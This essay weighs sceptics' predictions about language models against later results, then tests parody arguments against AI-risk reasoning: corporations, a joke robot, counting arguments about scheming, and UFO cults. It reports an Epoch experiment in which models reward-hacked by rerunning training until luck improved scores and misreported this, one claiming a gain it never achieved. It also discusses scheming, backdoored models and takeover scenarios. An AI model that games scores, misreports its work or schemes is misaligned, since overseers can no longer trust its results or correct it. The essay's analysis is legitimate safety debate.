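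In Bender and Koller's other test, GPT-2 had to continue a passage in which a man running from a bear, with nothing but some sticks, asks a survivalist for advice. In one continuation, the advice was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. Another began "#YouCanDoIt". When they replaced the survivalist with the film character Crocodile Dundee, the advice was to hug the bear and die. They thought GPT-2 failed because it did not know what the words meant.

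Bender and Koller were explaining one model's failure, and they did not say that larger models would fail in the same way. Chatbots now give much the same advice about bears as park rangers do. If ignorance of meaning caused the earlier model's bad advice, then either later models have learned something about meaning or a model can give good advice without doing so. Bender and Koller could accept the second possibility, since the internet is full of advice about bears. But then we can predict little about which tasks a model will fail from its ignorance of meaning.

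### Who predicted what

Other sceptics published lists of errors or made predictions. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wrote about GPT-2's mistakes in January 2020, and that August he and Davis collected the results of 157 tests of GPT-3. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and his co-author Massimo Chiriatti tested GPT-3 on mathematics, meaning and ethics. LeCun discussed the limits of text in an earlier interview with Fridman, in January 2022. The linguists Noam Chomsky and Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull, who works on AI, criticised ChatGPT in The New York Times. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has tested whether language models can plan. Chollet designed a set of puzzles called ARC to measure how well a system learns something new.

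| Date | Who | What they said | Did it rest on next-word prediction? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Bender and Koller | "Three plus five equals" is beyond "any pure LM" | Yes | GPT-3 could already add |
| 2020 | Bender and Koller | GPT-2 gives useless advice about bears because it does not know the meaning of the text | Yes, but as an explanation | Later models give sensible advice |
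| 2020 | Marcus and Davis | GPT-3 makes many errors about everyday situations | No, they reported test results | Later models corrected most of the errors |
| 2020 | Floridi and Chiriatti | Seeing GPT-3 as the start of general AI is "merely uninformed science fiction" | Partly; they also cited their three tests | Its successors are far more general, but people disagree about what counts |
| 2022 | LeCun | No model that learns only from text, however powerful, will know that pushing a table moves the object on it | No, it rested on what texts leave out | Chatbots answered correctly within about a year |
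| 2023 | Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull | A program like ChatGPT may misread "John is too stubborn to talk to", and cannot explain anything | Yes, in part | Models read the sentence correctly; the claim about explanation is still in dispute |
| 2022–2024 | Kambhampati | Language models cannot plan, or check their own plans, without help | Yes | A model with more reinforcement learning solved 98% of his standard problems, but far fewer disguised ones |
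| 2024 | Chollet | Larger language models alone will probably not solve ARC | No, it rested on the fact that a model stops learning after training | A model that reasons at length passed 85% six months later |

LeCun's prediction is as clear as Bender and Koller's and failed almost as quickly. It rested on his view that people don't write down what everybody knows. However, the interview put the answer into writing, so a later model could have read it there. Testers can avoid this problem by changing the question, for example to a mug on a book that someone slowly pulls across a desk, and models get ordinary variations like this right too. Either texts contain more about the physical world than LeCun supposed, or models can work out more from them.

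Marcus and Davis made no prediction in their list. OpenAI had refused them access to GPT-3, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the tests for them, most at two different settings. They marked the successes as well as the failures, which makes the list more useful than one of failures alone. But they wrote the questions to look for weaknesses, so we can't use the list to estimate how often GPT-3 failed in ordinary use.

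It is also hard to say whether Floridi and Chiriatti were right. *Imitating Imitation*, a reply to their paper, argues that their three tests had significant flaws. Even with better tests, a later model's success would not settle whether GPT-3 was the beginning of anything, because their remark was about how to interpret GPT-3.

Chomsky and colleagues derived a possible mistake from the way a model learns. "John ate" means that John ate something, so a program that reasons by analogy may take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John won't talk to somebody. It actually means that John is too stubborn for anyone to reason with. They wrote only that a program might make this mistake, so a model that reads the sentence correctly does not refute them. Their main complaint was that such systems can describe and predict but not explain. Even if a model writes a good explanation of why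 apples fall, they could still deny that it is explaining anything.

Kambhampati's tests offer sceptics more support. In the standard version, a model must plan how to rearrange stacks of blocks. GPT-4 solved about a third of these problems in 2023, and almost none after the researchers replaced the words with meaningless ones and left the logic unchanged. In September 2024 o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, solved 98% of the standard problems and 53% of the reworded ones. An ordinary planning program solves every problem in both versions. o1-preview's lower score on the reworded problems suggests that it still relied partly on familiar words, as sceptics would expect of a system that learned from text.

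In ARC, the solver sees about three examples of how one grid of coloured squares turns into another, and must apply the same rule to a new grid. Chollet found that average people scored about 85%. When an interviewer suggested in June 2024 that the best language model might solve the test within a year, Chollet said he doubted it, but that it was a question for experiment. The best score on the hidden test was then 34%, from a team that trained its model further on each new puzzle. In December OpenAI's o3 scored 76% within a spending limit and 88% with far more computing. Chollet has since released harder versions. He deserves credit for choosing a test in advance and keeping some puzzles secret so that models can't learn the answers beforehand.

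The table is a selective record, so it cannot show how often sceptics are wrong. The predictions about adding three and five and about pushing a table are still refuted. Both predictions were that *no* model of a certain kind would ever succeed, so one success is enough to refute them, however people found it.

### A shorter route and a longer proof

Two results from November 2026 show how far language models have come since then. One concerns the *minimum spanning tree* of a network. If a company wants to connect a hundred towns by cable and knows the cost of every possible link, the minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects every town for the least money. Computer scientists wanted a method that finds it without making random choices and in *linear time*, which means that doubling the number of possible links only about doubles the work.

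Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published one on 23 November. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that this had been a huge open problem for decades, and that his wife Dana had spent about two years on it. Khanna, Putterman and Song wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They checked the work of the model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, then simplified and clarified it.

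The new method will save very little time in practice. The best earlier one was slower by a factor of less than five for any network people could build, and a linear-time method that uses random choices has existed since the 1990s. But the result counts against the view that a language model can only repeat what people have written, because nobody had written this method down before. A sceptic can answer that the model combined techniques from earlier papers, but human researchers also work that way, and they had the same papers and didn't find the method.

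The other result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics that has been open since 1859. One form of it concerns how regularly prime numbers occur. If each whole number x above 1 had a probability of 1 ÷ ln x of being prime, there would be about 78,627 primes up to a million. There are 78,498, which is 129 fewer. Roughly, the hypothesis is that the error in this estimate for numbers up to n never grows much faster than √n, which is 1,000 when n is a million.

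On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independent checking programs had accepted it. On the day of the release, Aaronson (2026) used the old slogan "stochastic parrots" as a joke in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, though many readers thought he was insulting the models.

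Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but doubts that current AI could have found it alone. Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician, guided the work for months. Some evidence supports Marcus's doubt. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August a staff member simply asked an unreleased version of Claude to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, though it made progress on a related problem.

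Expert guidance is not always necessary, however. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays a comparison with the 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Marcus's point concerns how much credit the model deserves, but nobody who said "it only predicts the next word" in 2020 expected such a system to be a useful partner on this problem. Forecasters who knew much more about AI were also surprised. Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's (2026) *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, observed that a week earlier they still expected the proof in 2035.

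No human yet understands the proof. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that it would fill about 60,000 pages, and Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to extract its ideas. People who value proofs for what they teach can reasonably be disappointed, but their complaint is about how the proof is written and gives no reason to think that it is wrong or that the system that helped to find it was weak.

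### What sceptics got right

Sceptics said that language models would confidently state falsehoods, and the models still do. This prediction does follow from next-token prediction. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) consider facts that have no pattern, such as people's birthdays. They calculate that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model that has had only next-token training will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The model has learned what a birthday looks like, so it produces a plausible date.

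Later training could teach models to admit ignorance, but many tests discourage this. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average. A model therefore scores better by guessing, as would a student under the same marking scheme.

A newer kind of falsehood appeared in a test described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies progress in AI, tested whether models could invent a method for training other models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. Their target was the improvement that human researchers had achieved with a recent method, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper about that method.

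Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous reading that ignores how much its method slowed training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although the model claimed it did. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

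Owen and Bye think this was probably *reward hacking*, in which a system raises its score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. Learning to imitate text does not explain reward hacking very well. Learning from scores is a more obvious cause, so the falsehoods here may come from reinforcement learning, the same training that made models better at mathematics.

Newer models probably had the human paper in their training text, and they still did not match its result. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the method, without mentioning where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 tried the method and gave up after several bad results. The models therefore had trouble carrying out ideas as well as having them. But this is a single research task, and a human team with the same starting point and time limit might also have failed to find that particular improvement.

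Models also seem poor at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts on 60% of the pairs, or about 55, clearly below the estimate of 77% for people. It may have been little better than chance, since tossing a coin would match the experts on 46 pairs on average, and on 55 or more about one time in 25.

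In a rerun that November, Sarah Wang found that newer models scored near chance, and that GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly below it. With so few pairs, that lower score may only be bad luck, but it is no sign of improvement. In the same month, Khanna and colleagues credited GPT-6.2 Astra with the ideas for their algorithm.

The obvious explanation is that models do well where people can check the results, a pattern Kapoor and colleagues also see in AI's progress. After the Riemann proof, Yudkowsky drew a more worrying conclusion from this pattern. He expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which would include improving AI. Epoch's experiment counts against the simplest version of this prediction, because its models had a score to aim at and still failed. But each training run was expensive, and luck affected the result. Lean checks a proof for very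 little money and returns the same result every time, so a model can learn far more from it than from those runs.

Epoch also tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research. The previous February, a researcher there had found that AI failed all of the tasks he or she tried, and forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that by October the best models averaged 65% on a wider set of tasks. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

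Sceptics can fairly cite these results against anyone who thinks AI can already replace researchers, but the results are weaker evidence of limits on what AI can do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that such abilities are also getting harder to measure. None of the Epoch or TASTE findings shows that next-word prediction caused the failure, and anyone who says it did makes the same kind of inference that Bender and Koller made about sums.

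### "They are no longer next-word predictors"

Sceptics can fairly reply that the next-word argument was about systems that only predict text. Since then, developers have added reinforcement learning and tools such as calculators, search engines and Lean. If those additions produced the successes, the argument may have been right about pure predictors.

The additions do make a relevant difference, because after reinforcement learning a model's probabilities no longer just estimate what a human writer would put next. But a sceptic who makes this reply can't use "it only predicts the next word" as a reason to doubt today's leading models, because it is no longer true of them. Some sceptics try to keep the argument anyway, as Piper's readers did when they called the other training mere extra layers. If that training hardly matters, though, it can't explain why the old predictions failed.

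The reply is more convincing from people who said beforehand what a language model lacked, and several did:

- Bender and Koller allowed that a model might learn what programs mean if it could make use of tests of what the programs output.
- Kambhampati proposed in early 2024 that a language model should suggest plans while a separate program checks them and reports the errors.
- Chollet wanted systems that combine neural networks with a search through possible programs, and that adapt to each new puzzle.
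- Marcus had argued for years that neural networks need to work alongside programs that follow explicit rules.

Kambhampati's proposal is close to how models now work with Lean, and Marcus can point out that Lean is a program that follows explicit rules. It is less clear how far o3 supports Chollet. He guessed that it searched through many lines of reasoning, but a researcher at OpenAI described it as just a language model with more reinforcement learning. The reply works less well for LeCun and Chomsky. LeCun wanted a different design built around a world model, and Chomsky and colleagues did not suggest that scoring a model's answers would fix its faults.

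People who identified the missing part in advance deserve credit, but their being right is no reassurance that AI will stay weak. An argument for that conclusion has to show that nobody can supply the missing part. If a language model needs a checker to plan, engineers can add one, and they did so within a few years.

GPT-3 learned to sum numbers without any of these additions. In 2022 Google described Minerva, a model trained only by next-token prediction, with extra training on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. It had no calculator. When the researchers sampled many answers to each problem and took the most common one, Minerva solved 50% of a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. Forecasters had predicted in 2021 that the best score by that date would be about 13%.

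Reinforcement learning may partly bring out abilities that a model already has. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after this training. With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better. With hundreds of attempts, the original models solved as many problems or more. Suppose a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts. The chance that at least one of 200 independent attempts succeeds is

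1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

The model could produce the correct answer, but a user who sees only one attempt will usually get a wrong one. Training that raises the success rate from 2% to 80% makes the model far more useful without necessarily teaching it anything new. However, some of the successes in such a comparison may be lucky guesses, and other researchers have reported that longer reinforcement learning lets models solve problems that the original models could not.

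Extra attempts help much less when success is very rare. If a model had one chance in a billion of writing a correct proof, a million attempts would give it a chance of about one in a thousand. Nobody has reported a model that learned only to predict text producing anything like the spanning-tree algorithm or the Riemann proof. Pure prediction may therefore have a limit, though one far above the difficulty of adding three and five.

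## The critics' parodies under the same test

Critics have replaced the dangerous AI in AI risk arguments with corporations, a robot comedian and ordinary neural networks, and have compared the people making those arguments to a flying-saucer cult. These four parodies should go through the same five-step test as the counter-parodies.

### Corporations

Grace begins with a summary of the standard case for AI risk, which has three parts:

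1. Any given superhuman AI system will probably be *goal-directed*, meaning that it acts to bring about some particular outcome.
2. The outcomes that such systems aim for will probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe.
3. If most of these systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because they can take control of it from people, either rapidly or little by little.

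The second part depends on the claims that nobody knows how to describe human values fully and that a system with almost any other goal has a reason to gather resources. For example, an AI built only to maximise a company's revenue might serve the company well until it had enough influence to raise revenue in ways that blatantly harm society.

Grace then replaces "AI system" with "corporation". In the resulting argument, companies pursue goals because doing so is profitable. Revenue is not the same as human welfare, and nobody knows how to make human welfare a company's goal. Large companies seek power and can do far more than any individual. It would follow that corporations will probably destroy humanity or take control of its future. Grace agrees that companies cause real problems, but points out that people do not generally expect them to cause extinction.

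Both the parody and the original claim only that disaster is likely, so the parody does not exaggerate. A couple of premises do not carry over, such as the one about goals that emerge from machine learning, though Grace thinks the argument can do without them. The premise about intelligence also carries over only partly. A company can outthink any of its employees, but the original argument needs a system that can overpower humanity as a whole. Walmart employs about 2.1 million people, or roughly one person in 4,000, and the rest of humanity includes its competitors and regulators.

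The parody's conclusion can also mean either that companies would rapidly destroy humanity or that they might gradually take control. The first has plainly not happened, but the second is less absurd. By 1803, for example, the East India Company, a British trading business, had an army of about 260,000 and ruled large parts of India.

Grace considers three differences from AI that might explain why corporations do not destroy the world: they consist of people, who can restrain them to some extent; they are not smart enough; and they are not coherent enough, in that they do not pursue one goal consistently. Grace replies that the original argument would then have to mention these differences in order to apply to AI and not to companies, which the summary above does not do.

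The most convincing difference is that companies depend on people. In 1857 many of the East India Company's own Indian soldiers rebelled, and although the rebellion failed, Parliament ended the company's rule the following year. A company that set out to kill everyone would need staff to carry out a plan that would kill them too. AI systems also depend on people today, for chips and electricity, so the difference is one of degree. Companies could also come to depend less on people. If a company replaced all its employees with software that maximised revenue, it would be very close to the dangerous AI in Grace's summary.

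MIRI had described the difference in intelligence five years before Grace's parody, though in answer to another argument. It compared a single rack of computers in a server farm to several villages of Einsteins, which could grow by copying code, and no company can grow that way. But MIRI's comparison is a prediction about future AI systems, and a defender of the risk argument has to show that it will come true.

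The appeal to coherence is weaker. Grace notes that no physical system can be perfectly coherent, because finding the best action in every situation takes too much computation. Buyers may also prefer AI systems that predictably do their jobs over ones that look for strange new ways to achieve a goal. MIRI's own example of a complex system with a simple goal was a corporation that maximises its net present value, roughly what its future profits are worth today. That example is hard to reconcile with the claim that companies are harmless because they lack clear goals.

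The risk argument therefore needs another premise, that AI systems will be much more capable than companies and will depend much less on people. Researchers can investigate both parts of this premise without first deciding whether AI will cause a disaster. Grace does not treat the parody as a refutation either, and concludes that extinction from AI is a reasonable concern but that there is no good case for thinking it overwhelmingly likely.

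### The robot that tells jokes

In the Idle Words talk, Cegłowski imagined a team building a robot to say funny things. Every day they change its software and it tells them a joke. The jokes are feeble at first but improve, and the robot begins to help with its own redesign. One weekend, while the researchers are at home, it rewrites itself over and over. By Monday it is tens of thousands of times funnier than anyone who has ever lived. It greets the researchers with a joke and they die laughing, as does everyone else who talks to it. A few people manage to send messages begging it to stop. It replies that it only wants to be funny, but the reply is so witty that it kills them immediately. The robot then builds spaceships to find other species to amuse.

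Cegłowski called this a caricature of Bostrom's argument and said he wanted to "vaccinate" his audience against it. The caricature is funny, but whether it reveals a mistake in the argument depends on what he changed.

The parody changes how people die. In the original argument, the AI becomes good at planning and persuasion, and gets access to factories, laboratories and the internet. In the parody, the jokes themselves kill people. We have no reason to think that any joke, however good, could kill everyone who heard it, so this premise has much less support than the one it replaced. Some skills also have little room for improvement that matters. Grace's example is noughts and crosses, where no machine can do better than a careful person.

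If we restore the original premise, the robot becomes better at planning as well as at jokes, and it takes over the world's resources to amuse more listeners. The story is still silly, but it is now Bostrom's argument with a different goal. People who worry about AI already use a silly goal, making paper clips, to show that the danger does not depend on the AI having a sinister one. A critic cannot call the repaired parody's conclusion false without first showing that the original conclusion is false.

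The robot also improves 20,000-fold between six o'clock on Friday evening and nine on Monday morning. That is a little over 14 doublings in 63 hours, or one about every four and a half hours. In its reply to the talk, MIRI says its worry depends partly on the belief that self-improvement can produce doubling times closer to weeks than to years. At one doubling every two weeks, the same improvement would take more than six months.

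The parody does draw attention to a doubtful step, in which the robot repeatedly improves the part of itself that is good at improving things. Cegłowski argues against this step directly elsewhere in the talk. He says he cannot find the part of his brain that is good at neurosurgery, operate on it, and by repeating this become the greatest neurosurgeon in history. He suspects that AI systems are just as interconnected as brains. MIRI answers that software can change itself in ways that brains cannot. A program that finds a faster way to do its own arithmetic can install the change and restart, while a person who discovers a better kind of neuron cannot replace the old ones. Grace adds that a feedback loop can be real and still be slow. Technology, for example, has long helped people to improve technology.

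These are real arguments about self-improvement, and they would be just as good without the jokes. Ridicule alone is a poor guide to the truth because many true stories also sound ridiculous. In 1859 an English settler in Australia released about two dozen rabbits for hunting. By some estimates, the country had billions of them by the 1920s.

By the five-step test, the joke robot parody does not weaken the risk argument, because it substitutes a much weaker premise. It is still useful to people who found every step of Bostrom's argument plausible. They can identify where they stopped believing the parody and ask whether the matching step in Bostrom's argument has better support.

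### Counting possible goals

The next parody is more technical and comes with measurements. Its target is an argument about *scheming*, in which an AI system behaves well during training only because it expects this to help it pursue some other goal later. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who studies AI risk, discussed the argument in a long report called *Scheming AIs*. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, set a parody beside it. In short, the two run as follows:

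- Only a few specific goals would lead a model to behave well in training for honest reasons. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal. So there are many more possible schemers, and training will probably produce one.
- Only a few specific patterns would lead a neural network to do well on new examples. A network that had merely memorised its training examples could do anything at all on new ones. So there are many more possible memorisers, and training will probably produce one.

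Researchers call the failure in the second argument *overfitting*, meaning that the network fits its training examples without learning the pattern behind them. Belrose and Pope's example is a network that learned to add numbers of up to four digits from 992 sums. There are 100 million such sums and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the number of ways to assign an answer to every sum is 19,999 raised to the power of 100 million, which has about 430 million digits. Only about one in 10^185,000,000 of the assignments that agree with the training sums gets even half of the other sums right. If training picked one of these assignments at random, the network would have almost no chance of learning to add. Yet networks trained on this problem do generalise to sums they have not seen.

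Many researchers did make this mistake before the recent success of neural networks. They assumed that a model with more adjustable numbers than training examples would overfit. In fact, larger networks usually generalise better than smaller ones. But networks that generalise badly do exist. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained some to do well on their training examples and no better than chance on others, and these were often very similar to the good networks that ordinary training finds. So training must strongly favour some networks over others.

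This parody does well on the third step, because anyone with a computer can check that its conclusion is false. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges also compares counting arguments to one popular with creationists, who count the possible arrangements of a protein, observe that hardly any of them work, and conclude that evolution could not have found one that does. A protein of 100 units, each one of 20 kinds, has about 10¹³⁰ possible arrangements. But natural selection keeps small improvements and builds on them, so it does not have to find a working protein in one random draw.

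Grace draws a related parallel in response to Yudkowsky's claim that human values are fragile. Yudkowsky argued that an AI that had learned everything people value except their dislike of boredom might create a future in which one pleasant moment repeats for ever. Grace replies that a face is fragile in the same sense, since it looks badly wrong without a nose. A child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, but programs trained on photographs almost never do. This is a good reason to expect AI systems to learn what people value, but a weaker reason to expect them to act on it, because a scheming AI would also know what people value and would use that knowledge to appear trustworthy.

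### What "random" means

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. The answer then depends on how we list the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle is drawn inside a circle with its corners touching the edge, and a straight line is drawn across the circle at random. The problem is to find the probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle.

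- If we choose the line's two ends at random on the edge, the probability is 1/3.
- If we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle, the probability is 1/2.
- If we choose the line's midpoint at random inside the circle, the probability is 1/4.

Nobody can say which answer is right without knowing how someone will pick the line. The post's author thinks the same is true of an AI's goals, which depend on how developers train it. In the comments, the author gives another parallel. Of all the possible strings of DNA that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would produce a creature with legs, and most would produce blobs of brain. Yet most animals that are as clever as mice do have legs, because natural selection favoured legs.

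A reader objected that this reasoning would itself prove too much. If counting possibilities is worthless, the reader argued, we should think a superintelligent AI is as likely as not to spend its time building cartoon cat-girls. Nearly everyone would consider that goal very improbable, and the obvious reason is that it is one of an enormous number of possible goals. The author replied that economic pressure and the culture of AI companies select against it, and that without such knowledge we should not assign a probability at all, though few people could follow that advice for long. The author concedes that counting gives some evidence, but less when the method of counting is further from how developers really train these systems.

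The comparison with evolution has its own weakness, because a process can be very good at producing competent creatures without controlling what they want. Selection gave animals useful abilities through legs and working proteins. It was less successful at giving people the goal of reproducing, since many use contraception.

### Hubinger's and Carlsmith's replies

Evan Hubinger, who studies deceptive AI at Anthropic, replied in the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay that they should have counted programs instead of ways of behaving. Many different programs produce exactly the same behaviour, and more programs produce a simple behaviour than a complex one.

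For example, suppose every program is a string of 1,000 ones and zeros. A program that memorises its examples needs 600 digits to store them, which leaves 400 free, so there are 2⁴⁰⁰ such programs. A program that follows the right rule needs only 100 digits, and the computer ignores the other 900, so there are 2⁹⁰⁰ of these. Programs that follow the rule are therefore 2⁵⁰⁰ times as common, and this way of counting correctly predicts that networks will generalise.

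Hubinger then reversed the parody, arguing that if training favours simple programs, it may favour schemers, because pretending to be helpful is a simple strategy that works for many different goals. The result depends on how many binary digits it takes to specify each kind of program. If a schemer needs 200 and a model with the intended goal needs 300, schemers outnumber honest models by 2¹⁰⁰ to one. Swapping the figures reverses the ratio. Hubinger thinks the intended goal probably takes more digits, but nobody has measured either number. Belrose answered that this mathematics describes idealised computers and has little to do with real neural networks.

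Hubinger also cited an experiment in which his team trained models to misbehave when given a trigger. Safety training did not remove this behaviour from the larger models, which went on reasoning deceptively. Another commenter pointed out that the team had trained the deception into the models. The result is evidence that scheming would be hard to remove, but very little evidence that it would arise by itself.

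In reply, Carlsmith defends a version of the argument he calls "hazy", which he finds the most persuasive. It concludes only that scheming deserves substantial weight, because there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer. He gives the example of Bob, who went to a restaurant on Saturday in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian. If that is all we know, it is sensible to think he probably had Chinese food. We then learn that Bob spent another day playing golf, although the town has a thousand cinemas and only a hundred golf courses. Counting would have misled us about that day, but this gives us little reason to change our guess about what he ate on Saturday.

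Similarly, Carlsmith thinks it would have been reasonable to take overfitting seriously before anyone had run the experiments. Belrose and Pope would now need to identify the feature of training that prevents overfitting and show that it also prevents scheming. A schemer does not overfit, since it behaves intelligently on new examples and pursues its hidden goal on all of them. The hypothesis that training favours good goals and the hypothesis that it favours only competence both predict that networks will learn to add, so the addition experiment cannot help us choose between them.

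Belrose and Pope had anticipated that a defender might accept counting arguments about goals but not about behaviour, on the view that a model has something like a slot for its goal, separate from the machinery that pursues it. They argue that training does not produce such slots, because keeping general machinery ready for every possible goal is inefficient, and that a model's "goal" is only our summary of its behaviour. Carlsmith answers that people do have goals in a fuller sense. He gives the example of buying a ticket to New York because he wants to go there and knows that the flight will take him. If AI systems come to plan like that, he argues, it will be natural to explain their behaviour by their goals.

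The parody refutes the strict argument, in which the mere number of possible schemers makes scheming likely. It only weakens the hazy one, which Carlsmith described as "not especially principled". Belrose and Pope put the probability that schemers will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, but refuting an argument for scheming is not enough to justify such a low figure. They also mention evidence that training works against scheming. For instance, networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour suddenly when it sees a chance to escape. The low figure would have to rest mostly on this evidence, which they treat very briefly.

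### Visitors in robes

Cegłowski's other parody is about the people who make the argument. Visitors in funny robes come to your door and tell you that a UFO will arrive in two years and you must help prepare humanity. You talk for an hour, and they have a good answer to every objection you raise. If you take the *inside view*, judging the arguments on their merits, you are convinced. If you take the *outside view*, judging by the kind of situation you are in, you notice that the visitors wear beads, live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and you conclude that they belong to a cult and you should shut the door.

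The parallel is an objection to anyone who believes the argument for AI risk because they cannot refute it. Cegłowski had personal reasons to distrust that inference. He used to drive home at night listening to radio interviews with conspiracy theorists, and sometimes stopped under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He also cites an essay by Scott Alexander, who found one crackpot history after another completely convincing, although they contradicted each other.

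Being convinced may count for little if you are easily persuaded. Suppose that only 1% of claims as strange as the visitors' are true, and that you would come to believe 90% of the true ones and 80% of the false ones. If the visitors convince you after an hour, the probability that they are right rises from 1% to only about 1.1%. A stricter judge, who also accepts 90% of the true claims but only 1% of the false ones, could reasonably raise it to about 48% after being convinced.

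The outside view is therefore a sensible starting point, but Cegłowski's own talk opens with a case where relying on it alone would have been a mistake. In 1945, physicists preparing the first atomic bomb test wondered whether it might set the atmosphere on fire. Fusing two nitrogen atoms releases a great deal of energy, so they needed to know whether the reaction would sustain itself. The concern sounded like a doomsday prophecy, but Cegłowski calls it legitimate, and the physicists had to do the calculations to find out that it was a false alarm. He thinks AI is different because we understand minds much less well than the physicists understood nuclear reactions. If he is right, we have no comparable calculation to confirm people's fears about AI or to allay them.

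### Past false alarms

Many people make a broader version of this argument, in which they list past warnings that came to nothing and conclude that warnings about AI will come to nothing too. Alexander discussed an example in 2024. Someone had posted a long account of how people once feared that coffee would do great harm, as a reason not to fear AI. His counter-parody amounts to this:

- People warned about coffee, and they were wrong. So people who warn about AI are wrong.
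- People warned about coffee, and they were wrong. So people who warned about leaded petrol were wrong.

Scientists warned in the 1920s that lead in petrol would poison people, and it did, for decades. As Alexander notes, kings feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and people did plan revolutions in them, so coffee is not even a clear example of a false alarm.

Alexander admits that his own side argues in the same way. Stuart Russell likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how a nuclear chain reaction could do it. This example shows that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, which was already well known. It is no better evidence that superintelligence is possible than mistaken fears about coffee are that AI is safe.

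MIRI makes a similar reply to Cegłowski. Many people have believed they could fly, and nearly all were deluded, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost. To win the bet, they would have had to study the physics. Similarly, if the plant scientist Norman Borlaug had predicted that his work would save a billion lives, someone taking the outside view would have dismissed him, since almost nobody in history could truthfully say that. MIRI suggests that a useful objection should be harder to make against true claims than against false ones. For example, you can call someone a clown whether they say two and two make four or five, but you can derive a contradiction only if they say five.

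Both replies refute the claim that warnings are always wrong, but Cegłowski needs only the claim that strange warnings are usually wrong, which one success does not refute. To support that claim he needs a success rate, which depends on which warnings he counts. Scientists who warn about the side effects of a technology have a much better record than cults that expect flying saucers. As MIRI pointed out, some of the scientists who built AI worry about it, so it is not obvious that people with this worry belong with the cults.

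Two other things distort the record. Some warnings look false afterwards because people acted on them. Governments banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and programmers spent years repairing software that could not handle the year 2000, though people still argue about how much of that work was necessary. Predictions of human extinction have also all failed, but we can learn very little from this because nobody would be alive to record a correct one.

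The argument from false alarms can justify demanding strong evidence before believing in a disaster. It cannot justify refusing to look at the evidence.

### The seven objections compared

The critics' four parodies can now stand beside the three main counter-parodies, which use chimpanzees, harmful software, and brains or earlier language models.

| Parallel case | Does it match the strength of the claim? | Do we know its conclusion is false? | Is there a relevant difference? | Has anyone supplied the missing premise? |
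|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | Yes for "never"; less so for "not in proportion" | Yes, from observation | Perhaps: humans may be near a limit, and AI runs on people's computers | Chollet has proposed a limit, but it needs evidence |
| Worms and viruses | Yes for "always" | Yes, though few outbreaks lasted | Yes: large models need special hardware, but may be able to plan | Partly: closed models stay on known machines, and downloadable ones do not |
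| Brains and earlier models | Yes for the slogan; no for the octopus argument | Yes | Yes: brains learn by contact with the world | Yes, in 2020, but it fits newer models less well |
| Corporations | Yes | Yes for rapid destruction; not for gradual control | Yes: companies need people and are less capable | Partly: MIRI described it, as a prediction |
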